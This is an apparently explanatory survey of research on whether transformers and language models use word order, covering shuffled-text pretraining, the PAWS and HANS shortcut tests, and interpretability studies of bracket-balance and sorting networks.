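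In a RoBERTa model trained on QNLI, Pham and colleagues found that 15 of the 144 attention heads matched similar words in the question and the text, wherever they occurred. Switching these heads off lowered accuracy on the selected examples from 100% to 76%, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97%.

They also tried to make RoBERTa more sensitive to word order by first training it to detect sentences with two swapped words. After fine-tuning on RTE, its accuracy on shuffled examples was 64%, down from 81% without the extra training. But on normal text, its average accuracy on RTE rose by only one point, and its average scores on the five other tasks changed by less than 0.3 points. If these tasks often required word order, we would expect a larger improvement. The shuffling results may understate the need for order, because they leave out every example the models got wrong.

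### Shuffling the training text

A model might learn about word order in pretraining but stop using it after fine-tuning. So in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained new RoBERTa models on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence shuffled. They then fine-tuned and tested the models on normal text. For comparison, they pretrained one model without positional encodings and another on words drawn at random according to their overall frequency.

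| Pretraining | QNLI | SST-2 | RTE | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 92.5% | 93.8% | 73.6% | 94.5% |
| Shuffled sentences | 89.1% | 90.4% | 68.5% | 89.7% |
| Normal text, no positional encodings | 77.6% | 83.2% | 54.8% | 57.2% |
| Words drawn by frequency | 66.9% | 83.2% | 53.7% | 58.6% |

Shuffling the sentences lowered scores by only 3.3 points on average. Sinha and colleagues concluded that pretraining helps mostly by teaching a model which words occur together.

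The last column shows that the model pretrained on shuffled sentences uses word order. PAWS, described below, pairs sentences that have nearly the same words, and always answering "not a paraphrase" scores about 56% on this version. The models without positional encodings score barely higher, so the shuffled-text model must be using order to reach 89.7%.

The model could have learned to use word order during fine-tuning. To test this, the researchers shuffled the words in the fine-tuning examples too, then tested the model on normal text. Accuracy fell only slightly on QQP and QNLI, which suggests that those tasks depend little on word order, but it fell noticeably on the others. CoLA, RTE and PAWS seemed to depend on order the most.

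Pretraining on shuffled text made the models worse at grammar. Without fine-tuning, the normal model gave the correct singular or plural verb a higher probability than the wrong one in 91% of test sentences from one collection. The shuffled-text model did so in 59%, where guessing would give 50%. The models' GLUE scores differed too little to show this loss.

### How order survived the shuffle

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, examined the same models and found that those trained on shuffled text had learned something about order. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence, using only the words' final vectors. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80% of the time for the normal model, 72% for the shuffled-text model and 50% for the model without positional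 encodings.

That result is weak evidence of learning, because even arbitrary positional encodings provide some information about position. The shuffled-text model's encodings are better evidence. They had developed a regular pattern in which the similarity between two positions depended on the distance between them. Training on text with no order information should not produce such a pattern, and a small model trained on words shuffled across the whole corpus did not develop it.

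Ravishankar and colleagues identified three ways in which order information had survived.

- Language models split many words into pieces. Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before this split, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order.
- Some neighbouring words stay together by chance. In a random shuffle of n different words, each neighbouring pair survives with probability 1/n, which is 20% for a five-word sentence and 4% for one of 25 words.
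- Some words, such as "thank", are more common in short sentences, so a word gives a hint about how far away the end of the sentence is. A small model developed a pattern in its encodings when the researchers drew words at random but used different word frequencies for short and long sentences.

These leaks help explain the large gap between the shuffled-text model and the one without positional encodings. Adding encodings to the latter just before fine-tuning did not help on four of the five tasks. It did improve the score on the fifth, MNLI, but adding random noise also raised that score slightly, so the improvement probably had nothing to do with order. Fine-tuning therefore seems too short to teach a model to use positions from scratch, whereas the shuffled-text model had already learned to use them in pretraining.

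Ravishankar and colleagues also found tasks on which shuffled pretraining did more harm. Accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 62.9% to 55.7% on WinoGrande, where chance level is 50%. The average loss was 8.1 points across a group of tasks that depend more on context. An example of this kind of problem is working out who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." A reader has to know who did the explaining, and exchanging the two names reverses the answer without changing the word counts. Two of the tasks with the largest losses, WinoGrande and the reading test ReCoRD, had been filtered by their creators to remove simple cues.

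### Recovering order from the words

Even a perfect shuffle may remove little information if the original order can be inferred from the words. Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, tested this with a program that unscrambles sentences. The program starts from a random arrangement, cuts the sentence in three to five places and rearranges the pieces. It keeps the new arrangement if GPT-2, an older language model, gives it a higher probability, and repeats the process until it finds no more improvements.

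Random shuffling lowered performance on nearly all the GLUE tasks, but the loss was small or absent when the program unscrambled the sentences first. With the smallest standard GPT-2, unscrambled news sentences scored only 50 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original wording. GPT-2 nevertheless assigned them a slightly higher average probability than the originals, so a better search with the same model might not have recovered more of the original order.

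Sortedness is different, because the tokens of a shuffled list don't indicate whether the list was sorted before the shuffle. The words of some sentences don't determine their original order either. For example, the words of "The hungry cat chased the scared mouse" can also describe a mouse chasing a cat, and a program that picks the more likely arrangement will be wrong whenever the writer meant the other.

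Longer passages are harder to reconstruct. O'Connor and Andreas, whose measure of usable information appeared earlier, trained models with GPT-2's architecture to predict Wikipedia text. In each sequence, they altered the first 512 tokens and left the next 512 unchanged. They evaluated predictions separately on the first 256 unchanged tokens (mid range) and the last 256 (long range).

| Change to the earlier text | Usable information removed, mid range | Usable information removed, long range |
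|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle words within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace with the text just before it | 55% | 69% |

At long range, the right words in random order were less useful than older text from the same document. When the researchers shuffled words only within their sentences, the loss at long range was 55%, although the paper's abstract gives a figure below 15%. The percentages describe a small quantity, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%. The networks also always had some recent text in its normal order.

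These results are compatible with those of Whitammer and colleagues, because unscrambling one sentence with a long search is much easier than unscrambling hundreds of words while predicting the next word.

### Paraphrases that share their words

A test can require a model to use word order by pairing sentences that have the same words but different meanings. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built such a test, *PAWS*, because the QQP dataset contains few of these pairs. In only about 1,000 of its 400,000 pairs do both questions use the same words the same number of times, and 80% of those pairs are paraphrases. A model trained on QQP can therefore do well by labeling any two sentences with the same words as paraphrases.

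A program made harder pairs by swapping words of the same type within a sentence, for example turning "flights from New York to Florida" into "flights from Florida to New York". A language model filtered out unnatural results. The sentences in most of these pairs had different meanings, so for the Wikipedia part of the dataset the researchers also translated sentences into German and back, which usually reordered words without changing the meaning. Five people judged each pair.

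The table gives results on the sentence pairs made from Quora questions. The word-count model compares the counts of words and neighbouring word pairs in the two sentences. The word-matching model compares words across the sentences without modelling their order.

| Model | QQP test | PAWS, trained on QQP | PAWS, trained on QQP and PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Word matching | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
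| LSTM | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

Only 31.3% of these pairs are paraphrases, so the scores in the middle column are what we would expect from models that call almost every pair a paraphrase. A program that always answers "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%. After training on PAWS, only BERT clearly exceeds that. The word-matching model improves from 33% to 67%, still slightly below the 69% baseline.

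BERT's accuracy on QQP was 90.5% both before and after the extra training, so the ordinary test did not reveal the change.

PAWS may have its own shortcut. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers* (2021) reports that sentence pairs are less likely to be paraphrases when the swapped words are far apart, and that a classifier given only this distance scores 71.3%. This is weak evidence of a useful shortcut, because chance is about 69% and the test has only 677 pairs, giving a standard error of 1.7 points. The paper has better evidence that training on PAWS teaches models little about meaning in general. Models fine-tuned on PAWS scored over 90% at recognising paraphrases when the word overlap between phrases could vary, but were barely better than chance when every pair shared exactly half its words.

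### Near chance overall, near perfect on one class

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied a similar shortcut in models that decide whether one sentence implies another. Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. The first sentence implies the second in half of the pairs, so a model that answers "implied" whenever the words overlap scores 50%.

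BERT, trained on MNLI, scored about 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, its average accuracy across the 30 kinds of sentence pair was about 98% when the first sentence implied the second and 12% when it didn't. BERT answered "implied" for almost every pair, so its overall accuracy was 55%, close to chance. People recruited online scored 76% on HANS, with nearly equal accuracy on implied and non-implied pairs.

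Some of BERT's worst results were on pairs that swap subject and object, the closest equivalent here to count-matched pairs. It scored 0% on pairs such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". The training data did little to correct this, because 2,158 MNLI examples support the overlap rule and only 261 contradict it.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples like those in HANS to the training data. Most models now did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. The exception, a model that ignores word order, still did poorly on examples where word counts were not enough to determine the answer.

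These models might have memorised the sentence patterns, so the researchers repeated the training with some patterns left out. The table shows BERT's accuracy on the omitted patterns.

| Example of the missing pattern | Second sentence follows? | Trained on MNLI | With other HANS patterns added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | no | 0% | 100% |
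| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | no | 25% | 97% |
| The tourists by the actor called the authors. → The tourists called the authors. | yes | 100% | 100% |
| The actor and the professor shouted. → The professor shouted. | yes | 98% | 38% |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. → The banker ran. | yes | 100% | 3% |

BERT learned to reject sentences that swapped the subject and object without training on any of them. This is good evidence that it could use word order once the data made order useful. But it also began to reject sentences that did follow from the premise. The extra training weakened the overlap rule, and BERT seems to have learned new shortcuts for some sentence patterns.

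### Common and uncommon answers

Large language models are also affected by a different kind of frequency, which is how common the correct answer is as a piece of text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. On a simple cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same.

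*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) connects this effect to next-token prediction through Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence in the input with how common each possible answer is. If the coded message favours the correct answer over a similar one by 100 to 1, but the similar answer is 1,000 times as common in text, the combined odds favour the wrong answer by 10 to 1.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues followed up with *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), which tested OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering. They found large improvements, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. But o1 was still more accurate on likely examples and tasks, and it used fewer reasoning tokens on them.

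This effect is separate from a count-only rule, which depends on the tokens in the input. The lists 5 2 9 7 and 9 7 5 2 contain the same tokens, and both sort to 2 5 7 9. If a model sorts one list correctly but not the other, neither the token counts nor the frequency of the correct output can explain the difference.

When a model only has to judge whether a list is sorted, the frequency of the input may also matter. The sequence 1 2 3 4 5 is very common in text and 1 2 4 3 5 is not, so a model could classify both correctly by recognising the familiar one, even though they contain the same numbers. Familiarity would help much less with 17 203 388 911 and 17 388 203 911. A preference for one answer word over the other is easier to detect than reliance on familiarity, because it can be found by scoring the two classes separately.

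None of these scores is a reliable estimate for today's large models, because the shuffling experiments used BERT, RoBERTa and networks with GPT-2's design, and o1 dates from 2024. Current models can also write out each comparison or run a sorting program. If a model does either, a high score on sorted lists shows that it can carry out a correct procedure, but not that it can detect order without those steps.

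## What the learned rule does on new inputs

Networks with the same accuracy can follow different rules, and the difference may appear only on inputs unlike those in training. The best evidence comes from bracket and sorting tasks, because researchers have trained many copies of the same network on them and compared what each one learned.

### One training set, three rules

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers on the bracket data described at the start, in which every string meets both conditions for balance or neither. The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 networks, using five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data. Each network saw 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets, five times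 each. All 270 scored at least 99% on new strings from the same generator.

The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but incorrect nesting, such as `())(`. They counted rejection as correct, so the nested rule scores 100% and the equal-count rule, which only compares the two totals, scores 0%.

| Score on the new strings | One layer | Two layers | Three layers | Rule |
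|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61 | 0 | 5 | Equal-count |
| About 55% | 18 | 0 | 0 | First symbol |
| 90% or more | 0 | 15 | 13 | Nested, or close to it |
| Other scores | 11 | 75 | 72 | Mostly mixed |

The 18 networks in the second row gave nearly identical answers. They accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. Their score of 55% is the share of test strings that begin with a closing bracket. Among strings with ten opening and ten closing brackets, for example, half begin with a closing bracket. One in 11 is correctly nested and so is not in the test set. The share among the remaining strings is 1/2 divided by 10/11, or 55%. The networks applied their rule very consistently, even though a score this close to chance could easily be mistaken for guessing.

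The first-symbol rule can't explain these networks' answers to ordinary strings, like those in training. It would score only 75% on them, and the networks scored at least 99%. They must have used a better rule on ordinary strings and the first symbol on the new ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training, when it was useful, and that the networks later learned to suppress it only on ordinary strings. Two observations support this. Many one-layer networks that ended up comparing totals had scored about 55% on the new strings earlier in training. Also, all 18 first-symbol networks had trained without weight decay, which tends to remove parts of a network that no longer help. But the explanation remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not find the mechanism inside the networks.

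Li and colleagues also conclude that networks tend to follow one rule or another, with little in between. The networks did form clusters when plotted by their answers. But more than half of the networks are in the table's last row, and only three of the 270 rejected every new string. The three-layer networks varied the most.

### Depth, weight decay and luck

No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, and all 60 one-layer networks with weight decay learned the equal-count rule. Two-layer networks were the most likely to learn the nesting rule. Weight decay made that rule more common in two-layer networks but less common in three-layer ones, which is evidence against the idea that weight decay always favours the simpler rule. The number of heads made no detectable difference. All the LSTMs scored above 60% on the new strings, so none had learned the equal-count rule.

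Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the training data, could also change the score on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points. Two experimenters who each trained a single network with different random seeds might therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the design learns nesting. Networks that learned the nested rule tended to do so long after their accuracy on ordinary strings had levelled off, so stopping training as soon as that accuracy is perfect can change which rule the network ends up with.

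### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues wanted to predict how a network would treat the new strings from its attention on ordinary ones alone. They examined the attention weights at the end-of-sequence token, where the network produces its answer. In the ordinary string `())())`, more brackets have closed than opened at positions 3, 5 and 6. A head tracks these violations if its weights on those three positions are all higher, or all lower, than its weights on the others. The researchers looked for heads that did this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violating and non-violating positions.

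Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% later rejected more than half of the new strings. The absence of such a head was less informative than its presence, since 32% of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head.

For a stricter test, the researchers fitted several predictors to some of the networks and applied them to the rest. The table gives each predictor's AUC for distinguishing networks in the nested cluster from the others. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

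| Information used | New networks with familiar settings | New networks with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the predictor has seen a combination of depth and weight decay before, those two settings predict the rule better than attention does, so there is little reason to look inside the network. For a new combination, the settings are almost useless, but attention is still somewhat informative.

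A head that predicts the nested rule may not help to compute it. Li and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of head. Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only when the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise give more weight to the other positions. To test what the heads contribute, they made every head attend equally to all the positions available to it. This removes the attention patterns, but the nested rule is still possible because a transformer can check brackets with uniform attention, a result they credit to *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023).

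Networks with violation-detecting heads then did worse on the new strings, as we would expect if those heads help check nesting, while networks with sign-matching heads did better. Sign-matching heads therefore indicate that a network has learned nesting, even though they interfere with it. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are a side effect of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

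The same change lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 points on average, and its effects on ordinary and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Someone who tested only ordinary strings would have concluded that attention patterns hardly matter.

The researchers repeated the study with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front begins the question with "Doesn't", while a model that has learned the grammatical rule begins it with "Does". The training sentences fitted both rules. Attention to the main verb's auxiliary predicted which rule a model had learned, with an AUC of 0.76, but removing that attention had almost no effect on the answers. A predictive head can therefore interfere, but does not do so in every task.

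### Changing the rule by changing the data

Wang and Murfet used the same bracket task to test whether the choice of training strings can determine the rule. They started from the theory that, among solutions with equal loss, Bayesian inference favours the one with the lowest local learning coefficient, and they assume that ordinary training does roughly the same. The coefficient measures how tightly a solution constrains the weights. It is low if many small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

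For networks that had learned each rule, they estimated how the coefficient would change if any one of 1,024 training strings were given more weight. The strings whose estimated effects differed most between the two rules included two recognisable types.

- An almost nested string is a balanced string followed by two extra closing brackets, such as `(())))`.
- An almost equal string has totals that differ by two, and at least as many of its prefixes have too many closing brackets as have too many opening ones. An example is `)()())`.

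Both rules reject strings of either type because the totals are unequal, so adding more of these strings leaves each rule with perfect training accuracy. The original data contained 100,000 balanced and 100,000 unbalanced strings. Wang and Murfet changed only the unbalanced half and trained 100 new networks on each version.

| Training data | Unbalanced strings removed | Strings added | Average score on the new strings |
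|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 31.0% |
| More almost nested strings | 36,600 | 18,300, two copies each | 0.4% |
| More almost equal strings | 67,100 | 19,000, four copies each | 49.7% |

With more almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned the equal-count rule. More almost equal strings moved the average towards nesting, but less strongly, even though the researchers added about twice as many. They attribute the difference to how rare each type already was. Only about 0.5% of random strings are almost nested, compared with 3.7% that are almost equal.

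This is strong evidence that the data can determine which rule the classifier learns, but weaker evidence for the theory. As predicted, the almost nested strings raised the coefficient of the nested solution and left that of the equal-count solution nearly unchanged. The almost equal strings lowered both coefficients, the nested one by more, although the theory predicted that they would raise the equal-count one. This still shifted the rule toward equal counts, as intended.

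The first result also shows that negatives can look hard without testing order. An almost nested string is correct until its last two brackets, but a network can reject it by comparing the totals, so training on such strings doesn't require the network to check the order. Comparing the totals can't reject one-swap negatives, because the swap leaves the totals unchanged.

### Two tests inside one classifier

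The experiments so far compare whole networks. Causal scrubbing tests a detailed account of how a single network reaches its answers. Such an account lists the parts of the network that matter and the fact about the input that each part passes on. If the account is correct, we can replace a part's output with its output on a different input for which the same fact is true, and the network should perform as well as before.

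One such account describes a transformer with three layers, two heads per layer and full attention. The model classified random strings of up to 40 brackets with 99.99% accuracy. According to this account, the model worked from right to left, as follows.

1. A head in the first layer computes, for each position, the share of opening brackets from there to the end of the string.
2. Two later heads carry out a count test, which passes if the share for the whole string is exactly one half.
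3. Another head in the last layer carries out an order test, which fails if the share from any position onwards is above one half.

For `())(`, the shares of `(` from positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 through the end of the sequence are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The sequence passes the count test because the first share is 1/2, but it fails the order test because the last share is greater than 1/2.

The researchers measured success as the percentage of loss recovered, where 100% is the original network's loss of 0.0003 and 0% is the loss of 4.30 after randomly exchanging the network's outputs between strings.

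| Account | Loss recovered | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Count test and order test | 88% | 0.52 |
| The same, but the count test also requires an opening bracket first | 93% | 0.30 |
| Detailed account of how the network computes both tests | 72% | 1.22 |

The broad account did fairly well. The detailed one did much worse than 72% suggests, because the baseline of randomly exchanged outputs is confident and often wrong, which makes it very easy to beat. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that gave every string a 26% probability of being balanced would have a loss of 0.57. The detailed account leaves the network with about twice that loss. The researchers defend the account by saying that the altered network is also very confident, so its errors add a lot to the loss. They expect that rescaling its outputs would bring the loss well below 0.57. That is plausible, since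 rescaling can repair a weak but correct signal, but they did not test it.

The first row also shows how a wrong account can look right. The 88% result alone would not have revealed that the check on the first bracket was missing. Strings that begin with a closing bracket usually fail the other tests as well, so leaving out this check has little effect on random data. The order test's own contribution is also hard to see, because few random strings have equal totals, begin with an opening bracket and still break the nesting. The researchers also left out the harder strings in the training data, on which the network did worse. Their account describes how the network classifies random strings, and it may not apply to strings chosen to separate order from counting.

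### Information that is present but unused

A common way to look for a rule inside a network is to train a probe, a small model that predicts some fact from the network's internal vectors. A probe may recover the depth, meaning the number of brackets still open at each position, even if the network doesn't check brackets by tracking depth.

A transformer could work this way. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes a two-layer design by Yao and colleagues for strings with several types of bracket. The first layer gives equal weight to every bracket so far, with a value of 1 for opening brackets and −1 for closing ones, so its output at position t is the depth divided by t. In `([{}])`, the depths are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The second layer uses depth to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket, which determines the type of closing bracket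 that can come next.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested whether trained networks depend on depth in this way. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to predict the next bracket in strings with 20 bracket types and depths of up to 10. For brackets that closed at least ten positions after they opened, the networks were at least 98.2% accurate. Probes could recover the depth and the distance between brackets. The second layer's head put about 98% or more of its attention weight on the most recent unclosed bracket.

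The researchers then intervened on each kind of information. In harder versions of the task, with more types or greater depths, removing the directions that the depth probe used did not change accuracy. Removing the main directions for distance barely changed it either, although removing the same number of random directions lowered it considerably. But blocking the single attention link to the most recent unclosed bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link.

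In further experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that the depth and distance directions help determine where the second layer attends. The networks can do without the directions a probe finds, but this does not show that they never use depth.

In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) got the opposite result on a related task. The strings in this task mix several types of bracket, and each type has to balance separately, so `([)]` is allowed. When Singh removed one direction associated with depth from the final vectors of a one-layer transformer, the share of strings it handled perfectly fell to almost zero. Removing random directions had no effect. This measure is strict, because one mistake makes the whole string wrong. A network that was right at each position 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get 0.5%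 of 50-bracket strings completely right.

The two tasks need depth to different degrees, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Singh's network had to list every bracket that could come next, and a closing bracket is allowed exactly when the depth for its type is above zero. Sharma and colleagues' networks had to choose the right type of closing bracket, which depth alone does not determine. Singh also changed only the final vectors, from which the network directly computes its answer, so the experiment does not test whether earlier steps depend on depth.

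Similarly, a successful probe for "these neighbours are out of order" would not show that a sortedness network uses that information. To test that, an experimenter has to change the information and see whether the network's answer changes.

### Two ways to sort

Networks trained to sort can also reach perfect accuracy by different methods. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues trained transformers to write out 16 different whole numbers in ascending order. The networks had two layers, one head per layer and causal masking, but no positional encodings. They reached 100% accuracy on the training length.

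One attention layer is enough for this task, so the researchers tested whether trained networks used the second by switching off only that layer. Some networks still sorted their lists perfectly, and the others sorted almost none. Switching off the first attention layer made every network fail. The researchers call the networks that can do without the second layer single-stage and the others two-stage.

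Only the two-stage networks could sort lists much longer than those used in training. Their accuracy stayed almost perfect even on lists that contained every number in the vocabulary, while the single-stage networks became less accurate as the lists got longer. Ordinary tests at the training length would not have distinguished the two kinds of network.

Whether a network became two-stage depended largely on its starting weights. When both layers started with weights of the same typical size, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. When the second layer's starting weights were 30% larger, all 100 did, and when the first layer's were 20% larger, none did. The researchers suggest that the layer with larger weights learns first. If the first layer solves the task early, the second may never start contributing.

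### Why close numbers cause failures

These networks sort a list by repeatedly looking for the smallest number larger than the one they just wrote. In a single-stage network, the head gives most of its weight to this number but also some to slightly larger ones. At the training length, about 3.6 tokens received a weight above 0.04, compared with about 1.5 in the two-stage networks. Gatmiry and colleagues think that later parts of the single-stage network then pick the right number from this group. This is easy when the candidates are far apart, as in 12 31 58 90, but in a run of consecutive integers such as 40 41 42 43 they are as close as they can be. Single-stage networks failed to sort such runs even at the training length.

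In two-stage networks, the first attention layer mostly handles small gaps between numbers, and the second handles larger ones. When the next number was only one higher than the last, many of these networks still found it without their second attention layer. The first layer also seems to help the second by setting an upper limit for its search. When the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number, the second layer's attention usually landed between the last number written and the chosen one.

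Runs of consecutive integers hardly ever occur in training. If the numbers come from 1 to 256, about one in 4 × 10²² random lists of 16 is such a run, and the networks were trained on about 250 million lists. Small gaps become common in longer lists because more numbers have to fit into the same range. For K different numbers from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and the share of gaps equal to 1 is K/N.

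The same effect can make a sortedness classifier seem unable to handle long lists. Suppose a classifier compares each pair of neighbours but cannot tell which of two consecutive integers is larger. It then misses any swap of such a pair. The last column gives its accuracy on a balanced test with negatives that each contain one swap.

| Numbers in the list, from 1 to 256 | Average gap | Gaps equal to 1 | Accuracy of the classifier |
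|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6.25% | 96.9% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 87.5% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 75% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 50% |

The classifier's accuracy falls to chance even though it attends to every position and its rule does not depend on length. Unfamiliar positions, or attention that spreads out over long inputs, could also cause such a decline. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter can keep the length at 16 and choose numbers that are close together, or lengthen the list and increase the range of numbers in proportion. The second test works only if training included the whole larger range.

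Gatmiry and colleagues also varied the length of the training lists. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 numbers were 89% accurate on fully consecutive lists, and those trained on lists of 64 were 100% accurate. But networks trained on longer lists failed on large gaps, which had become rare in training. The weakness therefore depends on which gaps are common in training as well as on the method.

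The link between a removable second layer and poor length generalisation also depends on the network's design. With two heads in each layer, single-stage networks could sort long lists too. With four layers of one head each, networks that needed only their first attention layer again failed on longer lists, while those that needed at least two succeeded.

### The reverse result for finding a minimum

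The two-stage method is not always better. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same two-layer design to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Switching off the second attention layer again showed that some networks were single-stage and others two-stage, but this time the single-stage ones did better on longer lists.

The two-stage networks had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum. This is more common in longer lists, since neighbouring values in sorted order are about 240 apart on average in random lists of 16 but only about 4 apart in lists of 1,024. Single-stage networks handled these cases better but did worse on some lists with repeated numbers. The researchers suggest that repeats require more precise attention. If the second-smallest number occurs n times, its copies together receive more weight than the minimum unless the minimum's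 attention score is higher by at least log n, which is about 4.6 for 100 copies.

In both tasks, a method's performance on long lists depended on whether the inputs it handled badly became more common with length. The single-stage method handled small gaps badly when sorting, and the two-stage method handled crowded values badly when finding a minimum. To predict how well a network will generalise, we therefore need to know whether it uses its second layer, which inputs cause it to fail, and how often those inputs occur at each length.

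### From passing every check to learning order

Even if a sortedness network makes no mistakes on count-matched pairs, one-swap negatives or longer lists, whether it has "learned order" depends partly on which inputs we mean. There are 10,000 lists of four digits, so an experimenter can test them all. A network that gets every one right computes sortedness correctly at that length, whatever its method, but it may still fail on lists of five.

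For longer lists we have to rely on samples. If a network makes no mistakes on n random examples, its error rate on examples from that generator is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 0.03% for 10,000 examples. A sorting network that failed on every run of 16 consecutive integers would still pass such a test, because the generator would almost certainly never produce one. Adding hard negatives makes the test more likely to catch particular failures, but only those that someone has thought of.

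The first-symbol networks raise a more difficult problem because they followed the first-symbol rule on new strings but a different rule on familiar ones. Tests on familiar strings would have correctly ruled out the first-symbol rule for those strings, but would not have shown that the networks used it on new ones. We therefore can't assume that a rule identified on some strings applies to others.

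Internal evidence can suggest which inputs to try next. For example, a head that spreads its weight over several nearby numbers is a reason to test consecutive integers. Switching off a layer can also reveal differences between networks with perfect scores before anyone tests them on longer lists. But those tests were needed to establish what the differences meant, which varied with the task and the number of heads.

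Evidence from inside a model may also depend on the inputs used to collect it. Li and colleagues identified sign-matching heads on ordinary strings, but a quarter of those heads consistently favoured violations on the new strings. A mechanism found on random lists may likewise work differently, or not at all, on other kinds of lists.

The most convincing evidence comes from using an account of the network's internals to predict an answer that would otherwise be surprising. Suppose a sortedness network seems to work like Bollig's construction, in which the first layer marks the 5 in 2 7 5 9 and nothing in 2 5 7 9. An experimenter can run the network on 2 5 7 9 but replace the first layer's output at the third position with its output there from 2 7 5 9. If the network uses the mark, its answer should change to "unsorted". The replacement also puts a 5 where there was a 7, so the experimenter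 should repeat the test with the output from 2 5 5 9, which is sorted but also has a 5 in third place. If the answer changes only in the first test, the network is responding to the order of the numbers and not just to the 5. Repeating both tests with other positions, other values and longer lists would show where the account holds and where it fails.
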